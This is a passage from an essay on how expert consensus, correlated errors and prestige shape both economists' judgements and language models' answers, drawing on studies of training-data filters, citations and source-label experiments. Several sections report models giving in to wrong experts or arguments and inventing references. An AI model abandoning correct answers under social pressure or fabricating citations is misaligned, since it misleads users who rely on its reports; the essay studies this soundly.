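Most scholars fall somewhere between the guru's follower and the lone archivist, and a standard formula shows what that costs. Suppose *n* experts each estimate some quantity with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. With *m* fully independent experts it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of independent opinions:

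effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For 40 experts, a correlation of only 0.05 gives 40/2.95, or about 13.6. At 0.2 the result is 40/8.8, or about 4.5.

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | 10 experts | 40 experts | 400 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 400 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 13.6 | 19.1 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 5 |

If the average correlation between scholars' errors is ρ, their combined opinions are equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent opinions, however many scholars are surveyed. At a correlation of 0.2, a survey of every economist would provide no more evidence than five independent opinions.

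How closely the experts agree doesn't reveal the problem either. If each expert's typical error is 10 points and ρ is 0.2, the 40 estimates will scatter around their average by about 9 points. Someone who assumed independence would expect that average to be off by about 1.4 points, but its typical error is 4.7 points, because the error the experts share doesn't add to the scatter.

The correlation that matters is between scholars' errors, not their opinions. If forty historians agree because each has found good payroll records, their opinions are highly correlated, but that doesn't make their agreement weaker evidence. Nobody can calculate ρ, the correlation between errors, for an unresolved dispute, because that would require knowing the right answer. Researchers can only look for things that might push specialists towards the same mistake, such as shared training, reliance on the same few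 datasets, journals that prefer certain results, and politics.

Boaz Miller's *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013) suggests how outsiders can judge whether scholars agree because they know something or because they share a bias or a common opponent. Miller thinks knowledge is the best explanation when the scholars share basic assumptions and mean the same things by their terms, when several different kinds of evidence seem to support the view, and when people of varied backgrounds and interests hold it. By these standards, the broad belief that institutions matter for development does much better than the particular estimate that depends on one table of settler deaths.

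### Names and training

If economists accept a claim partly because of who made it, a famous name can lead many of them to the same view at once. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, tested whether the source of a claim affects agreement among 2,425 economists in 19 countries. Each participant rated the same 15 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey randomly credited the statements to a mainstream source, a less mainstream one, or nobody. It listed each source's affiliation and the title of a publication to help participants place names they didn't recognise.

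Replacing a mainstream source with a less mainstream one lowered agreement by 0.26 points (22% of a standard deviation), and removing the source lowered it by 0.41 points (35% of a standard deviation). Yet 82% of participants said that people should reject an argument only because of its substance.

The participants may have been sensibly treating the name as evidence, as a model might when a specialist disagrees with it. Javdani and Chang answer this objection by comparing economists with different politics. The less mainstream sources were mostly to the left of the mainstream ones, and replacing a mainstream name with a less mainstream one lowered agreement by about 5% of a standard deviation among economists on the far left but by 36% among those on the far right. They argue that a real difference in credibility would not depend on the reader's politics.

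This answer isn't decisive, because a conservative economist who thinks Marxists are usually wrong has a reason, given that belief, to discount what a Marxist says. But whether the discount is rational hardly matters to an outsider counting how many scholars agree, because some of the agreement still comes from the name attached to the claim and the reader's politics rather than from an independent assessment of the claim.

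The effect is modest, but the formula is sensitive to modest effects. Suppose famous names shift a whole field's judgement by 0.22 standard deviations, upwards on some questions and downwards on others. The shared part of the variance is then about 0.22², or roughly 0.05, which is enough to make 40 opinions equivalent to about 14 independent ones. This is only an illustration, since the experiment measured agreement on a five-point scale, not error. Also, by a rough estimate, only about 15% of the people invited took part, and many statements concerned broad matters such as fairness and method, where economists may rely on names more than they would when judging a table of results.

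*Manufacturing 'Economics' Minds* (Javdani and Chang, 2025) reports the same kind of experiment on 2,735 economics students in 10 countries. Swapping the source lowered agreement by about 9% of a standard deviation among undergraduates and master's students, and by 23% among PhD students. The PhD students were also the most likely to say that only substance should count. Three-quarters of the students agreed with Dani Rodrik's remark that the profession's socialisation pushes economists to think alike, but agreement fell by 16% of a standard deviation when the survey attributed it to the heterodox economist Anwar Shaikh.

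Javdani and Chang suggest that graduate training teaches students to favour mainstream sources, or that students who don't favour them leave. Either process would give the remaining economists some of the same blind spots. Alternatively, PhD students may just recognise more of the names. Javdani and Chang surveyed each student only once, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

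### Politics

Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024), in *Political Language in Economics*, tested whether economists' politics were related to their published results. They matched members of the American Economic Association to campaign donations and signed petitions, and trained a program to predict these from phrases in the economists' articles. They then used the program to score other economists' politics and compared the scores with estimates from 237 papers on subjects such as job training, minimum wages and labour supply. Authors whose writing looked more conservative tended to report estimates that favour less government intervention.

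The practical difference can be large. One formula for the best top tax rate is 1/(1 + 1.5ε), where ε measures how strongly top earners' reported income responds to taxation. The average estimate of 0.31 implies a rate of 68%. According to Jelveh and colleagues, moving from the most left-leaning to the most right-leaning author in this literature would raise ε from about 0.20 to 0.44 and lower the best rate from 77% to 60%. These figures come from a fitted line, not from two actual papers.

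Jelveh and colleagues stress that the evidence is correlational. Research findings might change an economist's politics, although scores based only on each author's early papers gave similar results. Across 324 versions of the analysis, 93% of the estimates had the expected sign, but only 29% were positive and statistically significant on their own. The pattern also disappeared in 262 estimates less directly relevant to policy, including estimates of how institutions affect growth, so party politics is a poor explanation for the dispute over institutions and growth.

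Errors that stem from scholars' politics can cancel out if a field has enough people on each side. Jelveh and colleagues cite Californian voter registrations with 2.8 Democrats per Republican in economics and 44 in sociology. If left-leaning scholars tend to make a particular mistake, other scholars' answers will dilute it somewhat in a survey of economists but hardly at all in a survey of sociologists. Jelveh and colleagues suggest, as one possible remedy, giving extra weight to results that go against a field's average politics.

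### Seventy-three teams with the same data

*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) examines how much results depend on the analyst when everyone has the same data. Seventy-three teams used survey data from 31 countries to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Every researcher who finished became a co-author whatever the result, which removed the usual reward for finding something striking.

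The teams produced 1,253 usable statistical models. A quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were not distinguishable from zero. The teams reached 89 conclusions, because some drew separate ones for two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and judged that the data could not test it in 12. Breznau and colleagues recorded the teams' expertise, prior beliefs and 107 common analytical decisions, but these left 95.2% of the variation in the estimates unexplained.

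The spread looks less alarming when measured by effect size. *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes* (Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele, 2023) pointed out that 90% of the standardised estimates lay between −0.037 and 0.037, so nearly all were close to zero. *Reply to Mathur et al* (Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke, 2023) accepted that the effects were consistently small, but noted that many teams had still declared the hypothesis supported. *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (Engzell, 2023) added that the teams had really tested several hypotheses, since they could choose among six policy questions and more than one measure of immigration. Much of the variation was also between results from the same team.

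This is fairly encouraging for the idea that errors cancel, because averaging removes errors that come from idiosyncratic choices. Someone who read one team's conclusion had about a one-in-four chance of reading that immigration erodes support for social policies, while someone who saw all the estimates would find them bunched around zero. But averaging can't remove a flaw in the data that every team used. Engzell considers these data inadequate for a claim about cause and effect. If so, adding more models would make the estimate more precise but still wrong.

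Politics may have shaped the researchers' choices even here. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, sorted 71 teams by whether their members had said, before seeing the data, that immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The average estimate was −0.019 for the 9 anti-immigration teams and 0.014 for the 31 pro-immigration teams. The gap grew to 0.085 after controls for the researchers' disciplines and other traits, and five choices in setting up the analysis accounted for about two-thirds of that gap.

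That result is now disputed. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, argue that a coding error effectively excluded four teams that contradicted the hypothesis, and that the effect is no longer significant once the error is fixed. A blog post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, reports that 81 of the 84 models in their reanalysis show no significant effect. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that there was a coding error and stand by their conclusions. The result is weak evidence of political bias because the raw gap is tiny, one side has only nine teams, and the adjusted gap depends on how analysts classify the teams' disciplines. Jelveh and colleagues' correlation across published papers is stronger evidence.

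### The 90% threshold

Some findings are easier for outsiders to check than others. In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff compared growth and public debt in 20 advanced economies since 1946. Growth averaged around 3% to 4% a year in the groups with debt below 90% of GDP, and −0.1% above that level. Both authors were eminent, and Rogoff had been chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. Politicians in the United States and Europe cited the 90% figure when arguing for spending cuts.

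Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the result for a class and couldn't. Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their spreadsheet. *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?*, which he wrote with Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, circulated in 2013 and appeared in a journal the following year. It identified three problems with the original analysis. A formula had skipped five of the 20 countries. Some early postwar years were missing for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Every country in the high-debt group counted equally, however many years it had spent there.

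The formula became famous, but alone it changed the high-debt average by only 0.3 percentage points. The missing years and the weighting mattered more, especially together. Only one of New Zealand's high-debt years was counted, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. That year had the same weight as Britain's 19 years of high debt, when growth averaged 2.4%. With the missing years restored, New Zealand's average is 2.6%. Herndon, Ash and Pollin's corrected average for the whole group is 2.2%, compared with 3.2% for countries with debt between 60% and 90% of GDP.

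Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error but defended their weighting, and correctly pointed out that growth was still lower when debt exceeded 90% of GDP. The correction replaced the sharp drop in growth at that threshold with a more gradual decline, and neither version shows whether debt slows growth or slow growth increases debt.

The 90% threshold had two very well-known authors, but it was never a consensus, since other economists had questioned the causal reading from the start. The correction came from a university whose name Javdani and Chang used in their experiment to mark a source as outside the mainstream. A reader who judged the two papers by affiliation would have backed the wrong one. Anyone with the spreadsheet could have found the skipped rows in an afternoon, and a language model with access to the file can rerun the averages too. But it can't discover how many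 European soldiers would have died in Angola, so on the settler-mortality dispute it depends on specialists almost as much as anyone else does.

### When outsiders do worse

Defenders of deference reply, with good reason, that outsiders who reject the consensus usually do worse than those who accept it. In *Knowledge Overconfidence Is Associated with Anti-Consensus Views on Controversial Scientific Issues* (2022), Nicholas Light and co-authors surveyed Americans on subjects such as vaccines, evolution and genetically modified food. On most of these subjects, the people most opposed to the scientific consensus scored lowest on tests of scientific knowledge and rated their own understanding highest.

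Arithmetic also supports the reply. Suppose the majority view on yes-or-no contested questions is right 70% of the time. Always deferring to it gives the right answer 70% of the time, and always rejecting it 30%. Rejecting it selectively can do better, but by the same *a*/(1 − *a*) rule for switching answers, the reason for doubt must be more than 2.3 times as likely to arise when the majority is wrong as when it is right. For a majority that is right 95% of the time, the figure is 19. A general feeling that economists are biased is far too weak a reason, because people have that feeling whether or not the economists are right. A formula that skips five countries is a much better reason to doubt the average it produced.

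The reply is therefore strongest on settled questions, and against outsiders who have no specific objection or who prefer a fringe claim. It is much weaker when the dissenters are specialists. Half of the specialists surveyed leaned towards Albouy's criticism of the death rates, so an outsider who takes it seriously is siding with many specialists rather than trusting a private hunch. The reply also doesn't justify more confidence than the majority view warrants. In the example above, deferring means believing the majority view with 70% confidence, so even a model that defers completely has no grounds for an unqualified yes.

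## How prestigious sources shape what a model says

A model can repeat the view of the leading departments without attributing it to them, because their papers, and the many summaries of them, made up much of its training data on the subject. A person who defers to those departments, by contrast, usually knows which ones they are. Prestige can also affect a model after training, when a user, a search result or another program puts a professor's name beside a claim. Researchers can study this later effect with simple experiments. The evidence on training is thinner, because they mostly have to infer its effect from what a finished model has memorized.

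### Which text gets in, and how often

Developers don't train models on the web as they find it. Much of it is spam, adverts and boilerplate, so a program scores every page for quality and discards most of the low scorers. Tom Brown and co-authors described OpenAI's rule for GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They trained a classifier to tell Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had recommended from unselected web pages. A page with score *s*, between 0 and 1, then stayed in the training text with probability

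(2 − *s*)⁻⁹

A page that scored 0.9 had a 42% chance of staying, compared with 2.6% for a page that scored 0.5 and 0.2% for a page that scored 0.

OpenAI also repeated some sources more than others. It trained GPT-3 on Wikipedia about 3.4 times over but on less than half of the filtered web text, so a Wikipedia passage counted almost eight times as much as a passage from an ordinary site. Suppose 20 Wikipedia pages repeat the standard claim that libraries raised wages, and 60 ordinary pages of the same length survive the filter and report the payroll evidence against it. Only a quarter of the pages make the standard claim, but at GPT-3's rates they supply 72% of the training text on the subject.

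Suchin Gururangan and co-authors rebuilt this filter for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. It gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas. The scores did not match other sensible measures of quality, such as how factual a news source is. The filter favoured writing that resembled the text its designers had chosen, whether or not that writing was accurate.

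Filters have changed since. For *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Guilherme Penedo and co-authors had a language model grade about 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small classifier to imitate the grades. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 cut the dataset from 15 trillion tokens to about 1.3 trillion, and models trained on the smaller set did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The grading instructions focused on school-level knowledge to avoid favouring highly technical pages such as research abstracts. For *DataComp-LM* (2024), Jeffrey Li and co-authors similarly kept the tenth of web pages that most resembled example answers for assistants and posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply.

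These newer filters select for clear explanation and do not directly use the author's identity. They may still favour the credentialed consensus on a disputed question. A page that explains to a 14-year-old why some countries are rich will probably give the best-known answer and is unlikely to mention that the death rate for Uganda came from campaigns in Mali.

Research papers mostly enter the training data separately. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which documents an openly published model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a last stage of training on a smaller selection of data that includes academic papers and Wikipedia. The companies with the most capable models disclose little about their selections, so outsiders can't tell how much weight the *American Economic Review* has in them.

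### Why much-repeated claims are easiest to recall

A language model usually can't recall facts from a passage that appeared only once among the trillions of words it was trained on, if the question is worded differently from the passage. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Nikhil Kandpal and co-authors counted the training documents relevant to each of many trivia questions. The model BLOOM answered about 25% of questions correctly when roughly ten documents were relevant, and more than 55% when there were about ten thousand.

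Models also learn facts better when they see them in different wordings. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported in *Kimi K2* (2025) that a model trained ten times on the same Wikipedia text got about 24% of a set of factual questions right, while one trained once on each of ten rewordings got about 29%. Textbooks, lecture notes and newspapers all restate a famous finding in their own words, but they don't do this for an objection published in a single comment.

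The pattern is weaker for individual research papers. In *LLM-Metrics*, Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026) gave 17 models multiple-choice questions on the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer science papers, and compared the scores with the papers' later citations. The rank correlation was 0.15, so scores and citations shared only about 2% of their variation in rank. Questions about authors separated the papers best, which is consistent with models remembering papers partly through well-known names.

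The correlation was higher for papers from 2024 (0.19) than for papers from 2023 (0.06). Shen and colleagues take this to suggest that the models had not simply memorised citation counts, since the newer papers had almost no citations when training ended. But only 134 papers came from 2024, and the difference could easily be chance. All the papers were also very recent, whereas a result from 2001 has had a quarter of a century to appear in textbooks.

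### The papers that models name

The references that models give show a much stronger concentration. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence, without letting them search. Of the 69,557 references they produced, 40,529 matched a real publication. The median citation count of those publications ranged from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to 1,132 for GPT-5-nano, compared with medians between 50 and 100 for the four fields. Between 77% and 92% of the real references were free to read, compared with roughly half of all published papers.

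Part of the gap comes from the design. Every prompt asked for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" work, and a good librarian would also have answered with highly cited papers. Leaving out references that matched nothing also raises the medians if a model garbles obscure papers more often than famous ones. These omissions can't explain the whole gap, because 89% of GPT-5-mini's references were real and their median was still 1,036.

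None of the four fields is a social science. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) summarises experiments by Algaba and co-authors in which models writing reference lists also favoured highly cited papers and prestigious venues. According to Naser, an earlier study of economics topics found that more than 30% of the references from GPT-3.5, an old model, did not exist, and that its references became less reliable as prompts became more specialised.

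Naser's control condition may matter more for ordinary users. When asked the same questions without a request for references, the models gave no formal citation in any of 3,030 answers. Someone who asks a model why some countries are rich may get the settler-mortality result with no sign that it came from one disputed paper. Comparing several models doesn't help much either. References that only one model gave were genuine 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for those that three or more gave. A reader who keeps only the references that several models agree on will discard nearly all the invented ones, but probably also most of the little-known papers.

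Well-known papers can also influence how a model analyses data. City Journal, a magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, describes an experiment in which researchers gave 150 Claude agents New York Stock Exchange data and asked, among other things, whether trading volume had changed over time. Some agents measured volume in dollars and others in shares, and the two measures moved in opposite directions. The agents made some revisions after comments from another AI, but their results did not converge. When they were shown examples of top papers on similar questions, their results often converged because they copied those papers' methods.

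After that, the agents' agreement adds little evidence, just as forty economists who share a blind spot provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones. But the agents saw the papers themselves, so the experiment can't show whether they were influenced by prestige or by a good method.

### The political lean of the literature

A model trained on a literature may absorb its politics. The largest attempt to measure the politics of academic social science is James Manzi's *The ideological orientation of academic social science research 1960–2024* (2026), which used language models to classify about 600,000 English-language abstracts. The peer-reviewed study appeared in *Theory and Society*, a Springer journal. Manzi is a doctoral candidate in sociology at Oxford, according to The College Fix's *Sociologist looked at 180,000 academic papers over 60 years, 90% lean left*.

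The models first classified each abstract by whether it was relevant to current political or social debates. The European Conservative's *Oxford Study Reveals 90% Left-Wing Bias in So-Called Social Sciences*, a report by a partisan outlet, says 180,311 of 599,194 articles were. The models also scored each article from 0 to 10, where 5 was neutral and higher scores were further left, and most scored between 6 and 8. Manzi found that about 90% of the politically relevant articles leaned left. Every discipline's average was left of centre in every year and moved further left between 1990 and 2024. Economic content leaned less consistently than social and cultural content.

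The 90% figure applies only to the roughly 30% of articles that had a clear bearing on politics, so left-leaning articles made up about 27% of the whole and all other political articles about 3%. Left-leaning articles still outnumbered the others nine to one among those that a model would draw on for a politically sensitive question.

PsyPost's *New research finds a persistent and growing leftward tilt* lists several limits of Manzi's analysis. Abstracts may sound more ideological than the data and methods behind them, a view that counts as progressive in the United States may be moderate in Britain or Australia, and the classifying models have their own biases. Manzi got similar results with different models, databases and classification methods, which eases the last concern unless the models share a bias.

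Another difficulty is that the scale places every article on the American political spectrum of 2025, so an article from 1965 that took a middling position for its day may be rated right of centre on civil rights or the role of women. Some of the leftward movement could therefore reflect change in society as a whole rather than among scholars in particular. A lean also doesn't show that a finding is wrong, since an estimate that a minimum wage eliminated few jobs would count as left-leaning whether or not it was accurate.

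*Is Social Science Research Politically Biased?* (Ringgenberg, Shu and Werner, 2023) measures a paper's slant by which think tanks cite it, not by a language model's judgement. This assumes that conservative and progressive organisations cite research they can use. The measured slant correlates with researchers' own politics, as Jelveh and colleagues also found using the wording of economists' articles. The evidence that research leans politically therefore doesn't depend on Manzi's classifier, though the estimated size of the lean may.

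City Journal, which describes Manzi as one of the Manhattan Institute's own, argues that models are limited by their training on existing writing, including biased research. This is plausible, but Manzi scored articles and never tested models' answers about them. Academic papers are also only part of the training text, and post-training further changes how models answer. The argument is weaker for the disputes over growth than for crime or gender, because economic research had less political slant and economists' politics did not predict their estimates of institutions' effects.

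### Changing the name on an economics paper

A model that can search the web depends less on memory, but it then sees the names of authors, universities and publishers along with the claims. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) reports the only large experiment on the effect of such names that uses social science. The experiment used 330 economics papers, three from each of 110 journals, in 27 versions each. One version was anonymous, twenty carried the name of a single author, either a top-ranked economist or an invented person, and six carried the name of a university. Four models, acting as referees for a leading journal, rated all 8,910 versions from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is).

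The table gives the change in rating compared with the anonymous version of the same paper. An asterisk marks effects significant at the 5% level.

| Label | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top male economist | +0.39* | +0.03 | +0.40* | +0.23* |
| Top female economist | +0.29* | −0.04 | +0.35* | +0.18* |
| Invented male name | +0.09* | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
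| MIT | +0.22* | +0.12* | +0.12* | +0.11* |
| Harvard | +0.24* | +0.08 | +0.12* | +0.18* |
| University of Cape Town | +0.05 | −0.06 | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Chulalongkorn University | +0.03 | −0.15* | −0.08* | −0.02 |

GPT-4o mini scored papers about 0.40 points higher when they carried a famous man's name, a larger effect than the 0.30-point gap between papers in journals ranked 51st to 75th and papers in the top 25. An invented man's name added 0.09 points, so fame itself accounted for about 0.31. Famous names had no effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku's scores, but it rated papers higher if they came from MIT and lower if they came from Chulalongkorn, a respected university in Thailand. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the effects may well be different in current ones.

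The text never changed, so only the label can explain the differences. But the label changed a judgement of quality, and a model could rate a paper higher because it came from MIT without becoming more likely to tell a user that the paper's conclusion is true. Human economists respond to names too, but Pataranutaporn and colleagues warn against comparing the effect sizes in their study with those from experiments on human referees, which used different papers and tasks.

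In a companion test, the same models rated 1,220 papers with no names attached and still gave higher ratings to papers from higher-ranked journals. The models could therefore partly detect quality from the text, and a prestigious name raised the ratings further. But they may have been responding to polish as well as quality. GPT-4o mini rated papers fabricated by other models, which averaged only 1,427 words, about half a point above genuine papers from the best journals.

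Other evidence also suggests that an expert style can have the same effect as an expert label. *Who Endorsed It?* measured how a model's internal activity differed between correct answers written in the style of a professor and those written in the style of a high-school student, with neither mentioned in the text. Subtracting that difference from the model's activity made it less likely to follow a mistaken expert. Expert style and expert titles therefore seem to work partly through the same internal features, so removing the name from a paper may remove only some of its prestige.

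### Experts, friends and government offices

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions on reading, multi-step reasoning and ethics. Each prompt stated that one, three, five or nine friends, domain experts or other language models had all given the same answer. Across the questions, that answer was right half the time whoever gave it, so it carried no information and the sources differed only in their labels.

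When nine experts unanimously gave a wrong answer, the models agreed with them on 37% of the reading questions, 39% of the reasoning questions and 64% of the ethics questions. When the nine were other language models, the models agreed on 16%, 16% and 39%. Friends had about as much influence as other language models. These figures include questions the models would have got wrong anyway. When the prompt didn't report anyone's answers, the models got about 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong, so wrong experts added about 25 percentage points and wrong language models only about 5.

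Bajaj and Tiganj describe this as harmful conformity, but the models had no information that the experts were right only half the time. If a model gives its answer a 90% probability and real experts are right 80% of the time, one expert who disagrees lowers the odds on the model's answer from 9 to 1 to 9 to 4, which still favours keeping it. A second, independent expert lowers them to 9 to 16, which favours switching, and nine would leave almost no doubt. A model that treated the prompt as true should therefore have followed the nine experts nearly every time. The experiment shows that the word "experts" influences models' answers, but it can't show that the influence is too strong.

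A second experiment gave models conflicting answers from one human and one other language model. The models rarely changed their original answer, but when they did, they moved towards a human expert's answer 81% to 95% of the time, depending on the task. When the human was a friend, most changes were towards the other language model's answer.

Professional titles can have much larger effects on answers to exam questions. *Who Endorsed It?* tested a reasoning model on medical questions with an added line saying that a board-certified physician favoured a particular answer. The model's accuracy rose from 54% to 92% when the physician was right and fell to 19% when the physician was wrong. The model was small and the questions were hard for it, so a hint could make a large difference.

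In those tests the models could read a passage or work out an answer. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, removed that possibility. They showed 13 open-weight models two tables about an invented person, building or event that disagreed on one fact, such as a date of birth. The sources were invented too, so the models could have no memories of them. The measure of preference was

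preference = P(answer A, with source labels) − P(answer A, without labels)

If a model assigns a date a 50% probability when no sources are labeled, and 70% when the date is attributed to a government office and a competing date to a social media user, its preference for the government office is 20 percentage points.

The models usually favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. All 13 also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. But in most models, an academic title gave a private individual only a slight advantage. Together with the results for domain experts, this suggests that models respond more to a claim of relevant expertise than to a doctorate in itself.

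Repetition reversed the order. Showing a social media user's table twice under the same username moved the probability by 30 points on average and put the user ahead of the government in every model. Showing one copy from each of two users moved it by 34 points, but putting both usernames above a single table moved it by only 6, so the number of copies mattered far more than the number of people. Schuster and colleagues also told the models to weigh credibility and ignore repetition, which weakened the effect but in most cases didn't restore the original order. Retraining a small model for this purpose worked much better, reducing the effect by up to 79%.

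When a model searches, it may retrieve ten pages that restate a well-known paper and one that reports the objection. It may then favour the paper because more pages repeat it, even if none of them mentions where the author works. This repetition would add to the advantage the finding already had from training.

### When a label informs and when it replaces evidence

A source label can be a perfectly good reason to change one's mind. For a claim with evidence E and label L, the odds that it is true are

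odds after = odds before × P(E if true) ÷ P(E if false) × P(L if true, given E) ÷ P(L if false, given E)

The last ratio measures how much the label adds once the evidence has been taken into account. It is 1 for a short proof that anyone can check, so the author's name should make no difference. It is larger when readers can't see part of the work. A table of settler deaths doesn't show how carefully the researchers chose each figure, so a reputation for care is informative. That reputation would be less informative to a model that had also read Albouy's check of the sources.

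A label replaces evidence when better evidence stops making a difference once the label is there. To detect this, an experiment has to vary both. Here are invented figures for how likely a model thinks it is that libraries raised wages:

| Who reports the finding | Thin payroll records | Good payroll records |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown author | 45% | 75% |
| Leading university, label informs | 55% | 78% |
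| Leading university, label replaces evidence | 76% | 78% |

Better records raise the figure by 30 points when the author is unknown. When a label names the author's university, better records raise it by 23 points if the model treats the label only as added information, but by 2 points if the model uses the label in place of the evidence. An experiment that used only good records would show the same 3-point effect of the university in both cases.

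Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, came closest to this design. They asked four models for their view of 12 health claims, then presented a counterclaim from one of four sources, ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization. The supporting evidence also varied across four grades, from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial. When the evidence was weak, a more authoritative source by itself produced larger changes of view. Substitution would produce this pattern, but so might a sensible assumption that the World Health Organization would not endorse a flawed pilot study. Each model also wrote its own counterclaims, so differences between models partly reflect how persuasive those counterclaims were.

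All four models barely changed their answers on clearly false claims, whatever the source. Their answers changed more on claims that exaggerated a real effect or stated a reasonable position in absolute terms. If this pattern extends beyond health, prestigious sources would have little effect on answers to settled questions and more effect where the evidence is mixed.

Tang and Lin also tested whether a dissenting specialist's reliability affects how often models reverse their answers. Adding that the specialist might be wrong cut Claude Sonnet 4's reversal rate from 7.8% to 1.4%, while adding a good track record raised it to 8.8%. Grok 4.5's rate fell from 8% to 4% with the warning and rose to 12% with the track record. All five models moved in the right direction, though Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly responded to the warning. A label should have this effect if it is evidence about reliability,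 so blind deference is less likely to be the complete explanation.

Telling models to change an answer only if the excerpt supported the change partly helped. When the other assistant gave no reasons, the instruction cut the number of right answers that three models abandoned from 171 to 76. It helped much less when the other assistant argued for its answer. Claude Sonnet 4 gave in to wrong arguments 20% of the time, down from 25%, and most other models showed no clear change. On contested questions, each side has published its arguments, so a model will nearly always face the situation in which the instruction helps less.

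### From test questions to disputed social science

Apart from the experiment on economics papers, all these tests used invented facts or questions on reading, logic, ethics, health, law or science. Applying their results to questions about the causes of growth is an inference that needs caution, because Tang and Lin found that the direction of the expert label's effect depended on the subject. The label could therefore increase or reduce reversals in economics. Across all their questions, it made Claude Sonnet 4 reverse its answers 2.6 percentage points more often, an increase that came from contract law. On the medical and scientific questions alone, it made reversals 2.5 points less frequent and raised accuracy by 3.5 points.

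Source labels may matter more on contested questions, because the evidence leaves more room for doubt and a reader in doubt should give a trustworthy source more weight. Experiments offer only modest support for this. The models Qi and Lerman tested were easier to sway on overstated claims than on false ones. But in Bajaj and Tiganj's tests, an expert label swayed models more than a language-model label did by 25 points on ethics questions, only slightly above the 20 to 24 points on reading and reasoning.

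However, a source label should change a model's answer about a famous dispute less than its answer about an invented building, because the dispute has usually appeared thousands of times in the model's training data. Post-training may also have taught the model to mention both sides. When Tang and Lin attributed identical arguments to both sources, the label had only a small effect on newer models.

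Prestige also doesn't always favour one side. When the settler-mortality study came out, two of its authors were at MIT and several of its critics on schooling were at Harvard, so a model that followed elite universities would have no reason to prefer either side. Labels should matter more when one side has much less standing, as when a graduate student at Amherst challenged Reinhart and Rogoff. Their effect is harder to predict in the argument over the top 1%, where Piketty, Saez and Zucman have the academic fame, while Auten and Splinter work for the Treasury and a committee of Congress. In Schuster and colleagues' tests, models favoured government offices over every other kind of source, but the tests never compared a government office with a famous professor.

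## Model answers compared with those of leading economists

Experiments with invented sources can isolate the effect of a label, but they don't show how closely a model's answers match those of prestigious economists when the prompt names nobody. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) measured this by asking 15 models to vote on 885 economic propositions and comparing the votes with 45,983 responses that elite economists gave to the same propositions between 2011 and early 2026. They conclude that models do well where economists agree and fail where economists are divided, but their results support the first claim better than the second.

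### The Clark Center panels

The Kent A. Clark Center at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business regularly polls three panels of economists, one American, one European and one for finance. Chicago Booth's *Clark Center Panels* describes the members as senior faculty at the most elite research universities in the United States and Europe. Gordon and Dahl (2013) studied the American panel's first 80 questions in *Views among Economists*. They report that the panel's designers represented the top seven departments equally and included people of different ages and political persuasions.

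Each poll presents a short statement. Members answer "strongly agree", "agree", "uncertain", "disagree", "strongly disagree" or "no opinion". They rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and can add a comment. The center publishes each vote under the member's name.

In October 2024, a week after Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson won the Nobel prize, the Clark Center asked its American and European panels about institutions. Clark Center's *Institutions and Prosperity* reports that 31 American panelists strongly agreed that laws, constitutions, judiciaries and property rights substantially shape economic outcomes, 12 agreed and nobody disagreed. When asked whether democracies deliver substantially better growth in the long run, 6 strongly agreed, 30 agreed and 6 were uncertain. The European panel also agreed that institutions are important, according to Clark Center's *Institutions and Economics*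 (2024).

Acemoglu and Edward Glaeser, who have argued in print over whether institutions cause growth, both chose "agree" on the first statement. The poll had no question about settler mortality, which they disagree about. A model could therefore match the panel on both statements and still present colonial death rates to users as proof of how much institutions matter.

### How often the models matched

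Gürdal and Torul tested three models each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, ranging from older releases such as GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They told each model that it was an expert academic economist and asked it to choose one of the five answers, give one or two sentences of reasoning and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. They ran the models at temperature zero, which makes a model give its most probable answer every time.

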